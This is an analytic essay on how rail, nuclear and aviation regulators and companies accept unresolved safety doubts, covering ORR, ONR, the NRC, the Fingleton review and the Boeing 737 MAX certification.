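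In the European Union, directives of 2016 divided the same permissions between the Agency and the national safety authorities. The Agency certifies operators and authorises vehicles that will run in more than one country. If the operator or vehicle will run in only one country, the applicant may choose the national authority instead. National authorities also authorise infrastructure managers and fixed equipment such as signalling, but the Agency checks plans for trackside equipment in the common European train control system before the buyer invites tenders.

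Under the Common Safety Method, a national authority considering an authorisation must accept the proposer's declaration, and it may not ask for additional checks or risk analyses unless it can demonstrate "a substantial safety risk". ORR works under the same limits in Britain.

Requiring the regulator to demonstrate a substantial risk before it can ask for more tests is sensible where evidence is plentiful, because it stops officials from repeating work that an assessor has already checked. It is a bad rule for an assurance deficit, because the evidence is missing. If nobody has tested the doors in freezing rain, the regulator may need the results of that test to justify asking for it. The regulator could argue that an untested door is itself a substantial risk, but it would still bear the burden of proof.

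The bodies that certify conformity with technical standards have an easier test to meet. Where a standard calls for the risk assessment, such a body can decline to accept the declaration without showing that anything is dangerous, as long as it justifies and documents its doubts about the assumptions or the results.

One proposer's acceptance of a doubt can also carry over to another. Once a proposer has accepted a system, an assessor working for another proposer must not call the first safety assessment report into question, provided that the system will run in the same conditions and the two proposers use equivalent criteria. This saves money, but the "same conditions" test matters because a door tested only in Seville may later be used in Stockholm. The European Union no longer accepts reports from British assessors now that Britain has left.

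### Conditions of use for signalling

Electronic signalling has its own standard for safety cases, EN 50129, which the European standards body CENELEC published in 2003 and revised in 2018. The 2003 edition distinguishes safety acceptance, which is the status the final user gives to a product, from safety approval, which an authority gives once the product has met set conditions.

The standard provides for safety cases at three levels: a generic product, a class of applications, and a specific installation. Each case lists the conditions on which its argument depends. For example, a supplier of axle counters, which detect trains by counting wheels, may have no evidence of how the device behaves above 60°C. The supplier can make it a condition that the trackside cabinet stays below that temperature. Whoever writes the next safety case up must then show that the installation meets the condition,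 or pass it on to whoever runs the railway. An authority may also add its own temporary or permanent conditions.

A condition of this kind makes the railway responsible for managing the supplier's uncertainty. This is reasonable if the railway knows about the condition and can meet it, since a thermometer and a fan may cost far less than a new test programme. But conditions accumulate as they pass upwards, and the last people to receive them are often maintenance staff who had no part in agreeing to them. The Common Safety Method partly addresses this by requiring the proposer to keep a hazard record of each hazard, the measures against it and who is responsible for controlling it. The proposer must also document the assumptions that matter for operation and maintenance.

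### How Britain moved the authority

Britain has tried three arrangements for accepting a train operator's safety argument. The first came with privatisation, when *The Railways (Safety Case) Regulations 1994* came into force on 28 February 1994, shortly before Railtrack took over British Rail's track and signals. HSE accepted Railtrack's safety case, and Railtrack accepted the cases of the train operators who used its lines.

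"Accept" meant something different at each level. HSE had to be satisfied with Railtrack's case for health and safety. Railtrack only had to be satisfied that a train operator's arrangements would let Railtrack meet its own legal duties. HSE received a copy of each train operator's accepted case, but nobody outside the operator had to be satisfied with the whole of it. If Railtrack refused a case, the operator could take it to the Secretary of State, who could accept it instead.

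This made some sense, because the company that controls the signals needs to know what will run past them. But Railtrack earned much of its income from the train operators, so it had a commercial interest in their trains running.

On 5 October 1999 a commuter train passed a red signal at Ladbroke Grove in west London and collided with an express, killing 31 people. In 2000 the Health and Safety Commission, which then oversaw HSE, recommended that HSE take over the acceptance of safety cases from Railtrack, as a minister later confirmed in Hansard (2002). *The Railways (Safety Case) Regulations 2000*, made on 2 October, put this change into effect on 31 December 2000.

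This transfer happened before Lord Cullen published the two parts of his public inquiry report on the crash in 2001, so his findings cannot have prompted it. In the first part, he criticised Railtrack for failing to deal with a signal that drivers had passed at red eight times in about six years. He also criticised the railway inspectors at HSE, which had the authority by then, for trusting the companies too much. The inquiry later influenced the law through rules on escape from trains and on safety-critical work.

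Railtrack kept an advisory role under the 2000 regulations. On lines that it shared with other passenger operators, it had to get an independent body to assess each operator's case. Railtrack then sent HSE that body's report with its own recommendation. HSE made the decision and had to give reasons if it refused the case or departed from Railtrack's recommendation. HSE could also order an operator to revise a case it had already accepted. The public could inspect the cases, and an operator could appeal to the Secretary of State against a refusal.

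The third arrangement came from a 2004 European directive that required railways to hold certificates based on their safety management systems. Ministers used it to consolidate several sets of British rules. Responsibility for rail safety passed from HSE to the Office of Rail Regulation, as ORR was then called, on 1 April 2006. Most of *The Railways and Other Guided Transport Systems (Safety) Regulations 2006* came into force on 10 April, and the rest on 1 October.

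| Regulations | In force | Who accepted a train operator's submission | What the acceptance covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1994 | 28 February 1994 | Railtrack | Arrangements that affected Railtrack's own duties |
| 2000 | 31 December 2000 | HSE | The operator's case for health and safety |
| 2006 | 10 April and 1 October 2006 | ORR | The operator's safety management system |

The 2006 change kept a regulator's veto but applied it to something more general, the operator's management system. An inspector who accepts that system accepts how the operator finds and handles doubts, and may never see the doubt about the doors.

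The Department for Transport's *Explanatory Memorandum to the Railways and Other Guided Transport Systems (Safety) Regulations* (2006) explains that a common framework would make it easier to run trains across borders. It adds that the regulations ended the regulator's direct approval of new works and equipment because the Health and Safety Commission thought that whoever introduces a change is best placed to control its risks. The Commission also thought that this was not one of the highest-risk areas, where regulators should keep direct approvals, and that ending them here would give inspectors more time for serious problems.

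Network Rail, which had replaced Railtrack in 2002, objected to losing the rule that train operators must comply with its safety case. The government replied that the directive treated all the companies as equals in a shared system. Light rail operators feared that builders under commercial pressure would hand over new lines with safety problems unresolved, similar to what happened with the Nimrod's open hazards. They later accepted that the process was sound in principle for work under their own control, but that did not include the work they were worried about. Heritage railways wanted to keep the inspectors' approval, which most of them got for free.

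Evidence on whether any of these moves made passengers safer is limited. HSE's *Evaluation of The Railways (Safety Case) Regulations* examined the effect of the regime from 1994 onwards. ORR later published an evaluation that followed the 2006 regulations for three years, using existing data, a workshop and repeated industry surveys. Surveys can show whether companies found the new rules clearer, but they are weak evidence about deaths. Accident figures are not much better, because too much else changed. For instance, by the end of 2003 the railways had installed a system that brakes many trains automatically at red signals.

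The Hatfield accident is a reason not to expect much from the choice of who accepts a safety case. Four people died there on 17 October 2000, when a cracked rail broke under an express train. Railtrack had known about the cracks but had not replaced the rail. HSE, rather than a commercial partner, had accepted Railtrack's safety case.

### An assessor whom the client can overrule

The Common Safety Method left the proposer in charge of both the change and its assessor. The proposer picks and pays the assessor and may reject its conclusions. This arrangement draws much the same complaint as AI developers paying their auditors. The assessor can be a department of the proposer's own company, in which case ORR expects it to have different line management, take no part in developing the safety measures, and be free from undue commercial influence. ORR also says proposers should consider whether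 an assessor is free from financial pressure when choosing one, though the proposer's fee could itself create that pressure.

Accreditation is the best answer to the complaint. An assessor needs accreditation from a national body, which in Britain is the United Kingdom Accreditation Service, or formal recognition under equivalent criteria. The regulation requires periodic surveillance of recognised assessors, and the recognition body must restrict, suspend or withdraw recognition if they no longer meet the criteria. An assessor that signs whatever one client wants may therefore lose all its other clients, which deters a firm with fifty customers more than an in-house team with one. The assessor must also describe its investigation in its report. If QinetiQ had been required to do this, it would have found it harder to sign off the Nimrod case without reading the reports behind it.

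The written record of disagreement should also make a manager hesitate, since inspectors may read it after an accident. But the duty to record disagreement applies to the assessor's report, so there is nothing to record if the assessor has agreed to drop the point about freezing rain before finishing it. ORR recommends involving the assessor from the beginning, which gives the assessor a better view of the project but also gives managers more chances to persuade it to drop a concern. ORR warns assessors not to let early involvement jeopardise their independence.

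If the change needs an authorisation for placing in service, the regulator, ORR, receives the report with the technical file, including any record of disagreement, before it decides. Otherwise the proposer keeps the declaration in its own records. ORR may check how the proposer applied the method, but possibly not until the trains have been running for years.

A railway company's power to overrule its assessor is as justifiable as the same power in the defence sector, since the assessor is not accountable for any harm. The weakness is that the company can overrule its assessor and start running trains before any outsider knows. The 2000 regulations were better on this point. The assessor of a train operator's case worked for Railtrack, not for the operator that had written it, and the report went to a regulator who could still refuse the case.

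A modest fix would require proposers to send ORR, before the change takes effect, any report they disagree with, and would let ORR ask for a further test by documenting its doubts, as the certifying bodies already can. This would use some of the inspectors' time that the 2006 reforms were meant to save, but presumably not much, since few companies will want to put such a disagreement in writing.

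## Who accepts it in nuclear power?

In Britain, the company that holds the licence for a nuclear site decides whether the remaining doubt in its safety case is small enough to accept. A railway company has much the same power, but the nuclear regulator can hold up the work at each stage, and the licensee must tell the regulator when it intends to reject serious safety advice. Under American law, the regulator itself must find that a reactor will be safe enough before anyone may run it.

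The British nuclear regulator is the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR). It grew out of an inspectorate inside HSE and is separate from the railway regulator, ORR. Nobody may build or operate a nuclear installation without a site licence from ONR. The licence's 36 standard conditions, set out in ONR's *Licence condition handbook* (2017), divide authority between the licensee and ONR.

### Who signs inside the company

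Licence condition 23 requires the licensee to produce an adequate safety case for any operation that may affect safety, and condition 14 requires a proper process for writing and assessing these cases. ONR's *Safety cases*, a 2026 guide for inspectors, says a case should identify areas of significant optimism, uncertainty or weakness, and make clear how the licensee will deal with any outstanding issue that matters for safety. Competent people close to the work normally look after the case, but the legal duty to have an adequate one stays with the licensee.

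ONR's *LC 14*, the inspectors' guide to Licence Condition 14, sets out four steps that the most significant cases go through before work starts. First, the writers' colleagues check that the hazards have been identified and that the assumptions and methods are sound. People who neither wrote the case nor run the plant then carry out an independent nuclear safety assessment. Next, the nuclear safety committee, a panel of insiders and outsiders, considers the case. Finally, managers at an appropriate level accept the case by approving it.

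The amount of checking depends on how much harm could follow if the licensee planned or carried out the work badly, not on how likely that harm seems. For example, if engineers want to replace the software that controls a reactor's cooling pumps, and a failure could release radioactivity, the case needs the heaviest checks even if they put the chance at one in ten million. Unlike in the American military's risk matrix, a lower estimate of probability changes nothing. Somebody could still understate the worst outcome, but colleagues can usually challenge that more easily than a tiny probability that nobody can measure.

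The independent assessors can be the licensee's own employees. The Safety Directors Forum's *Independent Oversight Good Practice Guide* (2025), written for the British nuclear industry, treats oversight as independent if it is separate from the people who run operations. This separation protects assessors from pressure from the plant manager, but not from a board that wants to keep the plant running.

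### What ONR can stop

The licensee must divide construction, commissioning and major modifications into stages where appropriate, and ONR can require its consent before the licensee moves from one stage to the next or starts operating a plant. To get consent, the licensee must satisfy ONR that the step is safe and that the licensee has the procedures to control it. ONR's *LC 19(4) Consent* (2025), for example, recommends letting NNB Generation Company begin installing the first reactor pressure vessel at Hinkley Point C, the power station it is building in Somerset.

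Condition 29 lets ONR order the licensee to carry out tests after consulting the licensee. Unlike the railway regulator, ONR does not have to show a substantial safety risk first. If nobody has tested the pump software during a power cut, ONR can order that test. Under condition 31, it can also order a shutdown, and the plant then stays off until ONR consents to a restart.

The licensee needs ONR's permission only at the stages ONR chooses, and between them it goes ahead on its own managers' approval. No licence condition lets ONR order a reactor to run, so its power over operation is still a veto.

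Acceptance can also expire. Licensees review their safety cases periodically, and ONR would want a robust justification for any interval longer than ten years. If a review shows that the licensee cannot justify running the plant for the whole next period, ONR expects a safety case that is adequate for now, a strategy for shutting down by the necessary date, and a way of managing the uncertainty until then. The Ministry of Defence's temporary caveats would benefit from a similar deadline.

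### A committee that advises the licensee

Condition 13 requires a nuclear safety committee of at least seven people, at least one of whom must be independent of the licensee's operation. ONR approves its terms of reference and can have a member removed. A valid meeting needs five members, including one independent member, so four of the five can be the licensee's own staff.

ONR's *Technical Inspection Guide (TIG)* for this condition defines independence largely in financial terms. An independent member may not benefit from the licensee except through the fee for serving, which rules out employees, directors, contractors and consultants. Retired staff can count as independent if they are not the only independent member.

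The licensee's managers decide whether to accept a safety case. The committee may tell the board that a case is inadequate and recommend rejecting it, but ONR doesn't want the committee to approve anything, because that would blur its advisory role. If the managers intend to reject the committee's advice, even in part, the licensee must notify ONR as soon as practicable and give its reasons. It must also record those reasons in the minutes of the meeting where they rejected the advice and share them with the committee's chair.

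If the committee advises testing the pump software during a power cut, managers who think the existing tests are enough can overrule it. But ONR will hear about their decision and can order the test or withhold a consent.

The duty to notify covers only what ONR counts as advice, meaning a point that could significantly harm nuclear safety or lead to a breach of the licence if the licensee ignored it. The licensee may reject lesser points without telling ONR. Some threshold is necessary to spare inspectors notices about trivial errors, but this one is hard to apply to doubts, because a member who asks for a missing test may not know whether the result would matter. ONR's best protection is the full record of every meeting, which the licensee must send it within 14 days and which includes points that nobody classed as advice.

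A licensee can seek its nuclear safety committee's advice on an urgent safety proposal without waiting for a proper meeting, but only under arrangements that ONR has approved, and not for commercial convenience. ONR's *Approvals of (i) Nuclear Safety Committee Terms of Reference* (2026) deals with amendments to the Hinkley Point C committee's terms and its urgent procedure, each of which needs a separate formal approval.

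### Accepting a design with questions open

A reactor designer can ask ONR and the environmental regulators for a voluntary Generic Design Assessment before anyone has chosen a site. ONR distinguishes "issues", which the designer must resolve before ONR accepts the design, from "assessment findings", which a later licensee must resolve. ONR can therefore accept a design while listing its remaining gaps.

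ONR accepted the EPR, the French design for Hinkley Point C, in December 2012. In September 2024, 255 findings were still unresolved, according to ONR's freedom of information response, *GDA assessment findings for Hinkley Point C* (2024). Many of them may be minor, but someone could reasonably accept each one on its own and still be wrong about the reactor, because small risks add up. If each finding independently had a one in 1,000 chance of hiding a serious flaw (an invented figure), the chance that at least one did would be about 23%. At one in 100, it would be about 92%.

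Nobody has yet accepted these doubts on behalf of the people living nearby, because a reactor without fuel cannot expose them to radiation. The licensee will accept such a doubt if it starts the reactor with the finding still open, and ONR could refuse consent at that point. Until then, the licensee is mostly risking its own money, since resolving the finding late might mean tearing out finished work.

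The design also changes while people are answering questions about it, so an answer based on the original drawings may be wrong for the reactor that the licensee builds. ONR says that EDF and Areva, the companies behind the EPR, proposed 82 design changes during the assessment and before site licensing. ONR handled the changes under a formal issue, GI-UKEPR-CC-02, and lists them in its report on closing that issue.

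A dispute over another reactor, the Advanced Boiling Water Reactor, began with a challenge from inspectors rather than an assessment finding. The economist John Fingleton (2025) describes it in *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025*, the report of a taskforce set up by the prime minister. Hitachi-GE had put the spent fuel pool on the operating deck, as is standard for this type of reactor, and argued from experience abroad that the risk was ALARP. Some ONR inspectors objected, citing a 30 cm lifting limit at Sizewell B, a reactor of a fundamentally different design. The alternatives they raised included a second lifting system and a ramp that would have needed a 230-metre-long structure. After much extra time and expense, ONR accepted the original design.

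Fingleton considers the alternatives grossly disproportionate and thinks some would have increased the risk. He may well be right, but he does not cite the evidence behind his case studies, partly so that people could speak openly to him, and the inspectors might give a different account. The extra work did at least give ONR grounds for confidence that it had lacked. The company that paid for the work had no power to decide whether those grounds were worth the money, which is an ACARP question.

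### Reasonable assurance of adequate protection

Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, the American regulator must find that a reactor's operation "will provide adequate protection to the health and safety of the public" before licensing it to operate. The rules made under the Act require "reasonable assurance" of this. The standard therefore covers doubt about the risk as well as the risk itself, though neither phrase is defined numerically.

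The first US nuclear regulator was the Atomic Energy Commission, which also promoted nuclear power. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over the regulatory work in 1975. The president appoints its commissioners and the Senate confirms them. A panel of experts, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, reviews applications and reports its findings publicly. It advises the NRC but has no veto. A British nuclear safety committee advises the company rather than the regulator.

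An American licence does not oblige a company to run its reactor, and the company remains responsible for running it safely. But the regulator has endorsed a conclusion about safety, so it can't say, as HSE did about offshore platforms, that acceptance does not mean the installation is safe.

Somebody must still decide how much protection is adequate. A 1974 opinion in the US Supreme Court case *Morningside Renewal Council, Inc. v. United States Atomic Energy Commission*, a dispute over a university research reactor in New York, quotes a licensing board that declined to say whether a postulated accident would endanger the public. The board declined because the Commission had given it no criteria and it thought its members' "own personal views" were an inappropriate basis for the decision.

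### A reactor near Detroit

In *Power Reactor Development Co. v. International Union* (1961), the US Supreme Court had already considered when the question of safety must be answered. In January 1956 the company applied to build a fast breeder reactor, which makes more nuclear fuel than it uses, on the shore of Lake Erie about 35 miles from central Detroit. The advisory committee's report was "at best noncommittal" about whether the reactor would be safe. The Commission issued a provisional construction permit that August anyway, without a public hearing.

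Three trade unions objected, and the Commission then held long hearings. In 1959 it confirmed the permit, finding reasonable assurance that a reactor "of the general type proposed" could operate at the site without undue risk. It admitted that nobody had positively established that such a reactor could run without a credible possibility of releasing significant amounts of radioactive material, but it expected research to settle that before the reactor started up. In safety-case terms, the Commission had recorded an assurance deficit and let construction begin.

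The appeal court set the permit aside, holding that the Commission had to make the same safety finding to permit construction as to license operation. According to the ruling reproduced by Justia, a legal website, the court also thought it highly probable that a company with a construction permit would get an operating licence.

The Supreme Court disagreed. It held that Congress had planned a procedure in steps, and that the Commission could leave its definitive finding until the last one. Reactor technology was changing fast, and construction might solve some of the problems. The company had built at its own risk, and the Commission could not consider the money spent when deciding on the operating licence. Even after licensing, the reactor would have to reach full power gradually, with a public hearing at each step.

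Justice William Douglas, joined by Justice Hugo Black, thought this naive. He wrote that once an applicant has spent millions, it has the momentum, and "No agency wants to be the architect of a 'white elephant.'" Senator Hubert Humphrey had made a similar point when Congress debated the Act in 1954.

The majority had the better argument about money, since a rule that forbids a regulator to consider sunk costs is clear and courts can enforce it. But Douglas was more convincing about how officials behave. An official who wants to avoid a scandal can find the remaining evidence a little more persuasive than she would have before construction, without ever mentioning the investment.

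Later events did not settle the matter. The company got its operating licence, which fits Douglas's prediction but would also have happened if the research had answered the questions. In October 1966 a loose piece of metal blocked coolant flow and part of the core melted, but nobody was hurt. An opponent could call the accident proof that the doubts were justified, while a supporter could point out that the layers of protection worked.

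### Too much caution?

Hinkley Point C raises Douglas's worry again, but Fingleton's taskforce was more concerned about the opposite error. It found that regulators and licensees often demand more safety than the law requires, and that licensees rarely object because they fear delay or damage to their reputations. One company told the taskforce that it had avoided a modular building method partly because it thought the regulator would dislike it. The regulator said that nobody had asked. The licensee had formal authority over the decision but based it partly on a guess about the regulator's view.

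Fingleton's clearest example is a target for radiation doses. ONR uses a yearly dose of 0.02 millisieverts to someone outside a site as the level below which inspectors need not press for more. The figure starts from a risk of death of one in a million per year, which HSE treats as broadly acceptable. ONR divides that by an assumed 5% risk of fatal cancer per sievert:

0.000001 ÷ 0.05 = 0.00002 sieverts, or 0.02 millisieverts.

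The average person in Britain receives about 2.7 millisieverts of radiation a year, mostly from natural sources and medicine. One transatlantic flight adds about 0.08 millisieverts. The legal limit on public exposure from regulated activities is 1 millisievert a year.

The division assumes that harm falls in proportion to dose down to zero. Nobody knows whether that is true at very low doses, so the target imposes a requirement on engineers that rests on uncertain biology. Defenders reply that inspectors use the target only to decide when to stop, and that the international radiation protection community still considers the assumption the best tool available. Fingleton answers that both sides treat the target as a goal in practice. He is persuasive about the incentives, but he also says that the industry has an excellent safety record, and that record alone cannot show how much of the caution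 was unnecessary.

He wants the government to define what risk is tolerable, because that depends on how society values the benefits and dangers of nuclear power. Ministers would then direct ONR to presume that risks at or below the broadly acceptable level are ALARP. This would give inspectors the kind of criterion that the New York licensing board lacked, and make ministers answerable for it. It would not help inspectors judge whether a particular estimate of risk is credible.

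### Who settles a conflict between regulators?

A project may need permission from several regulators, any one of which can stop it. At Winfrith, a former reactor site in Dorset, the regulator changed after four years of asbestos removal, which led to the withdrawal of an approved plan. The site had to get another licence, although the work did not change. Fingleton puts the cost at £4 million for a year's delay and a further £4.5 million for postponing the next phase.

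He proposes a Commission for Nuclear Regulation, with five full-time members under ONR's chief nuclear inspector, to take the final decision on major or disputed matters. It could give directions to regulators during an application if a developer or a regulator asked. ONR would still regulate existing plants day to day. Until Parliament creates the commission, ONR would act as lead regulator by default.

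The Commission would have to weigh all the risks together, so it could stop one regulator from making another's problem worse. But it would also have a duty to promote speed and low cost, and developers could ask it to step in while inspectors were still asking questions. Fingleton insists that nobody outside ONR should intervene in its safety decisions. The legislation will have to specify how ONR keeps that independence if the Commission can direct it.

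The UK Government accepted all 47 recommendations in principle at the November 2025 Budget. The prime minister promised soon afterwards to legislate, and Policy Exchange's *Fingleton Review Comment* (2025) welcomed the promise. In *NIA response to Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce final report*, Tom Greatrex, chief executive of the Nuclear Industry Association, called the report an unprecedented opportunity to make regulation more coherent and efficient.

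In March 2026 the government said it would carry out the recommendations in full by the end of 2027, S&P Global reported. The plan immediately put a lead regulator in place, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *UK overhauls nuclear regulation*. ONR's *Positive progress made on nuclear Taskforce recommendations to reduce regulatory complexity* (2026) confirms that ONR is the lead regulator and works with the Environment Agency and the defence nuclear regulator. ONR's *Nuclear safety cases reset to remove complexity and duplication* (2026) explains that in June ONR replaced two guides on safety cases with one shorter guide, to help licensees return to safety cases that they use to run their plants.

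Campaigners have had less influence. According to minutes published by the UK Government (2026), officials discussed the review with non-governmental organisations in May 2026, and the groups complained there that the community forums for Sizewell C, a new power station in Suffolk, excluded them. Fingleton's Commission could hold public hearings, which might give such groups a better chance to question the evidence.

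### The American reforms

President Donald Trump ordered a reform of the NRC in May 2025, for reasons much like Fingleton's. The order said the NRC guarded against remote risks with too little regard for the cost. It called for decisions on new reactors within 18 months and told the NRC to reconsider the assumption that harm is proportional to dose. The NRC had until November 2026 to issue its final revised rules.

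The order also cut the advisory committee to the minimum that the law requires and required it to concentrate on new or noteworthy questions. Somebody has to decide in advance which questions are noteworthy, and if the committee examines only those, it is less likely to find a gap that the applicant and the NRC's staff have both missed. Supporters can fairly say that experts add little by repeatedly reviewing a familiar design.

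In June 2025 Trump dismissed Commissioner Christopher Hanson, who said the president had given no cause. An elected president has a stronger claim than an appointed commissioner to decide how much risk the country should bear, but a finding of reasonable assurance is a judgement about evidence. Commissioners who could lose their jobs over a delay have a reason to make that finding sooner.

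## Who accepts it in civil aviation?

In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must find that a design is safe before airlines can use it, much as the nuclear regulator must for a reactor. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has the same role in the European Union. But manufacturers' employees make many of the underlying findings on the agencies' behalf, and nobody has to sign a statement of the doubts that remain.

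### How a design gets its certificate

A type certificate approves a design, and each aircraft built to that design needs its own airworthiness certificate. Under the US rules in the eCFR, an applicant for a type certificate must show that the design complies with every applicable requirement, tell the FAA how it has shown this, and certify in a statement that it has complied. The FAA examines the design and, after all the tests and inspections, decides whether it meets the requirements and whether any feature makes it unsafe. If the FAA finds that the design complies and has no unsafe feature, the applicant is entitled to the certificate. The FAA therefore can't refuse because of general unease, although it has plenty of room to judge what is unsafe.

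A safety case argues that a whole system is safe, whereas an applicant for a type certificate mostly shows compliance with individual rules. Many of those rules were prompted by accidents, and the people who wrote them decided in advance what evidence would be enough. This works well for a conventional wing but less well for a system they didn't anticipate. A finding of compliance is also either yes or no, so it doesn't record how confident the engineer who signed it was.

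The FAA has formal ways to deal with designs that don't fit the rules. An FAA manager with delegated authority normally signs the decision.

| Route | When the FAA uses it | What it publishes |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalent level of safety | The design breaks a rule, but other features make up for it | A memorandum giving the reasons |
| Special conditions | The rules do not adequately cover a novel or unusual feature | The new conditions, in the Federal Register, usually with a chance to comment |
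| Exemption | The applicant asks the FAA not to apply a rule | The request and the decision, in a public docket |

EASA makes similar decisions in Europe, where it calls some permitted departures "deviations".

Formally, none of these routes lets an applicant sacrifice safety to save money. Special conditions must achieve the same level of safety as the ordinary rules, and an applicant for an exemption must argue that it would serve the public interest without harming safety. But it is hard to be sure that an alternative is "equivalent" when nobody has long experience of it. For example, the FAA set special conditions for the Boeing 787's lithium-ion batteries in 2007, and grounded the aircraft in January 2013 after batteries overheated on two 787s.

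Regulators openly consider cost when a manufacturer updates an old design. The new version can meet some older rules instead of the current ones if meeting the current ones would be impractical. Boeing used this exception for the 737 MAX, the latest version of an aircraft first certified in 1967. It asked not to install a modern crew-alerting system, which shows pilots what has failed and helps them decide what to deal with first. The FAA accepted that installing one would be impractical and too expensive, according to the House Transportation Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). This resembles an ACARP or ALARP decision, except that a public official made it.

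### Known faults left at approval

Aviation's closest match to a list of residual assurance deficits is the list of open problem reports. Engineers write a problem report when software or electronics behave unexpectedly, someone departs from the development plan, or a document is deficient. A report is open if nobody has formally closed it by the time the authority approves the product. Some open reports are harmless, for example when engineers have fixed and retested the fault but not yet held the final review.

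FAA's *Management of Open Problem Reports (OPRs)* (2022) and EASA's *AMC 20-189 The Management of Open Problem Reports (OPRs)* (2020) describe nearly the same procedure, which the two agencies developed together. Applicants may use another method if the authority accepts it. The applicant puts each report into the highest of four classes that fits:

- "Significant" means that the problem could contribute to a failure with at least a major effect on safety, or could affect compliance with the operating rules.
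- "Functional" means that it could affect how something works, with little or no effect on safety.
- "Process" means that somebody departed from the planned process in a way that cannot affect safety or function.
- "Life Cycle Data" means that a document or other record is deficient.

For a significant problem, the applicant must describe the mitigation or justification that makes the problem's effect on safety acceptable, and any limits on the equipment's use. If no mitigation or justification is sufficient, the applicant should fix the problem before approval. For the two lowest classes of problem, the applicant must justify the claim that the problem cannot affect safety or function.

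A supplier often cannot tell how serious a fault would be for the aircraft. Losing all thrust counts as a minor effect for an engine on its own, but it may be much worse for the aircraft. EASA therefore expects the engine maker to class such a problem as significant unless it can confirm that the effect on the aircraft would be minor. A supplier also can't take credit for a protection that another company controls without checking with that company. Conditions pass up the chain in a similar way in railway signalling, but an aviation supplier has to assume the worse case when it doesn't know.

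The European guidance also covers the function with three untested modes out of ten. EASA does not let a team record the missing tests as a process problem, even though the team failed to follow its test plan. When a requirement has not been fully verified, the effect on safety is still undetermined, so the report has to go into one of the top two classes. This is a good rule for assurance deficits, for the same reason as the American military's rule for unfinished software work.

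The applicant must also look for connections between open reports, since two faults may each be tolerable until they happen together.

A review board, typically made up of the applicant's own people, assesses all problems except documentary ones. The applicant then writes a summary for the other companies affected and gives it to the authority "upon request". The authority can ask for everything and withhold its approval, but it can also approve a system without reading the list of problems. If it approves without reading the list, the applicant has accepted the faults, but outsiders will reasonably assume that the authority did. Requiring the applicant to submit the summary of significant problems would add little work, since the applicant has to write it anyway.

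### Company employees who act for the FAA

The FAA has never had enough engineers to check every drawing and test, so under its Organization Designation Authorization programme it authorises companies to do certification work on its behalf. At Boeing, a unit of employees called authorised representatives does this work. Boeing pays them, but they are supposed to represent the FAA's interests when they decide whether Boeing's designs comply.

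The practical case for this arrangement is that the representatives know the aircraft, are there when engineers make decisions, and free the FAA's staff to concentrate on the hardest questions. A railway's in-house assessor has much the same advantages but only advises the company, while a Boeing representative can make a finding that counts as the government's.

In November 2016, while the 737 MAX was going through certification, Boeing surveyed its representatives. Of those who replied, 39% perceived "undue pressure" and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. Boeing's management therefore had a warning from the people the FAA was relying on, although the survey can't establish how often pressure changed a finding.

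### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX's engines were larger than its predecessor's and sat in a different position on the wing, which made the aircraft less stable in some conditions. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which moved the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to push the nose down. MCAS relied on one angle-of-attack sensor, which measures the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS did not compare their readings. A false high reading from the sensor in use could make MCAS push the nose down repeatedly.

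The House committee's investigators reconstructed what people at Boeing knew.

| Date | At Boeing | At the FAA |
|---|---|---|
| November 2012 | A test pilot in a simulator takes more than 10 seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation and finds the result "catastrophic" | No evidence that Boeing passed this on |
| June 2013 | Staff plan to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, to avoid extra certification work and training; an authorised representative agrees | No evidence that the representative passed this on |
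| March 2016 | Managers approve a redesign that gives MCAS more power at low speed | Officials agree the same day to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual, unaware of the redesign |
| June 2016 | A representative raises concerns about repeated activation and false sensor readings; colleagues discount them | The representative does not pass them on |
| August 2017 | Boeing finds that a warning of disagreement between the two sensors does not work on most of the fleet; a representative agrees to wait until 2020 for the fix | The representative does not pass this on |

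The FAA assumed in its guidance that pilots would respond to such a malfunction within four seconds. Boeing recorded the 10-second result in at least six internal documents between 2015 and 2018, and at least four representatives knew about it. Boeing told the committee that it had no duty to share those documents. That may be legally correct, but the test contradicted an assumption on which the safety of MCAS depended.

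Keith Leverkuhn, who ran the 737 MAX programme, and Michael Teal, its chief project engineer, approved the March 2016 redesign of MCAS. Teal told investigators he had not known at the time that MCAS relied on one sensor, that it could activate repeatedly, or that a test pilot had taken so long to respond. He had relied on the programme's engineers, none of whom he formally supervised. As with the Nimrod, the person with the authority lacked the information. After the redesign, Boeing did not reanalyse what would happen if MCAS failed, so nobody gave Teal a new list of doubts to accept.

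Boeing also had a financial reason to present MCAS as a minor change. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million on each aircraft if the FAA required simulator training for pilots moving from the previous model. Southwest had ordered 200 aircraft and had options on another 191, so the promise could have cost Boeing nearly $400 million.

The FAA certified the first 737 MAX on 8 March 2017. On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 crashed, killing all 189 people on board, after a faulty sensor triggered the aircraft's MCAS software more than 20 times. The FAA told airlines to tell pilots how to deal with false sensor readings, but let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. That December, the FAA estimated that about 15 more fatal crashes could follow over the life of the fleet if the fault wasn't fixed. The FAA knew of the danger by then, so it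 accepted the risk by waiting for the fix.

On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, killing all 157 people on board and bringing the total for the two crashes to 346. Another false reading had set off MCAS. China, the European Union and Canada grounded the aircraft before the FAA did on 13 March. Other countries could close their airspace to the aircraft despite its American certificate, which gave passengers there a second safeguard.

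### What investigators found and Congress changed

The House report blamed faulty technical assumptions by Boeing's engineers, a lack of transparency by its managers and "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA". Democratic staff wrote it, and the committee's Republicans called it "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. The airlines also faced serious questions. A Lion Air mechanic supplied photographs as proof of his repair to the sensor, but Indonesian investigators rejected them because they showed a different aircraft.

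Other inquiries support the central findings, though. The Transportation Department's Office of Inspector General (DOT OIG) concluded in 2021 that the FAA did not completely understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. It also found that Boeing's certification unit was not structured to give its staff enough independence. Yet Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process. That is more worrying than a broken rule would have been, because better compliance might not have prevented the crashes.

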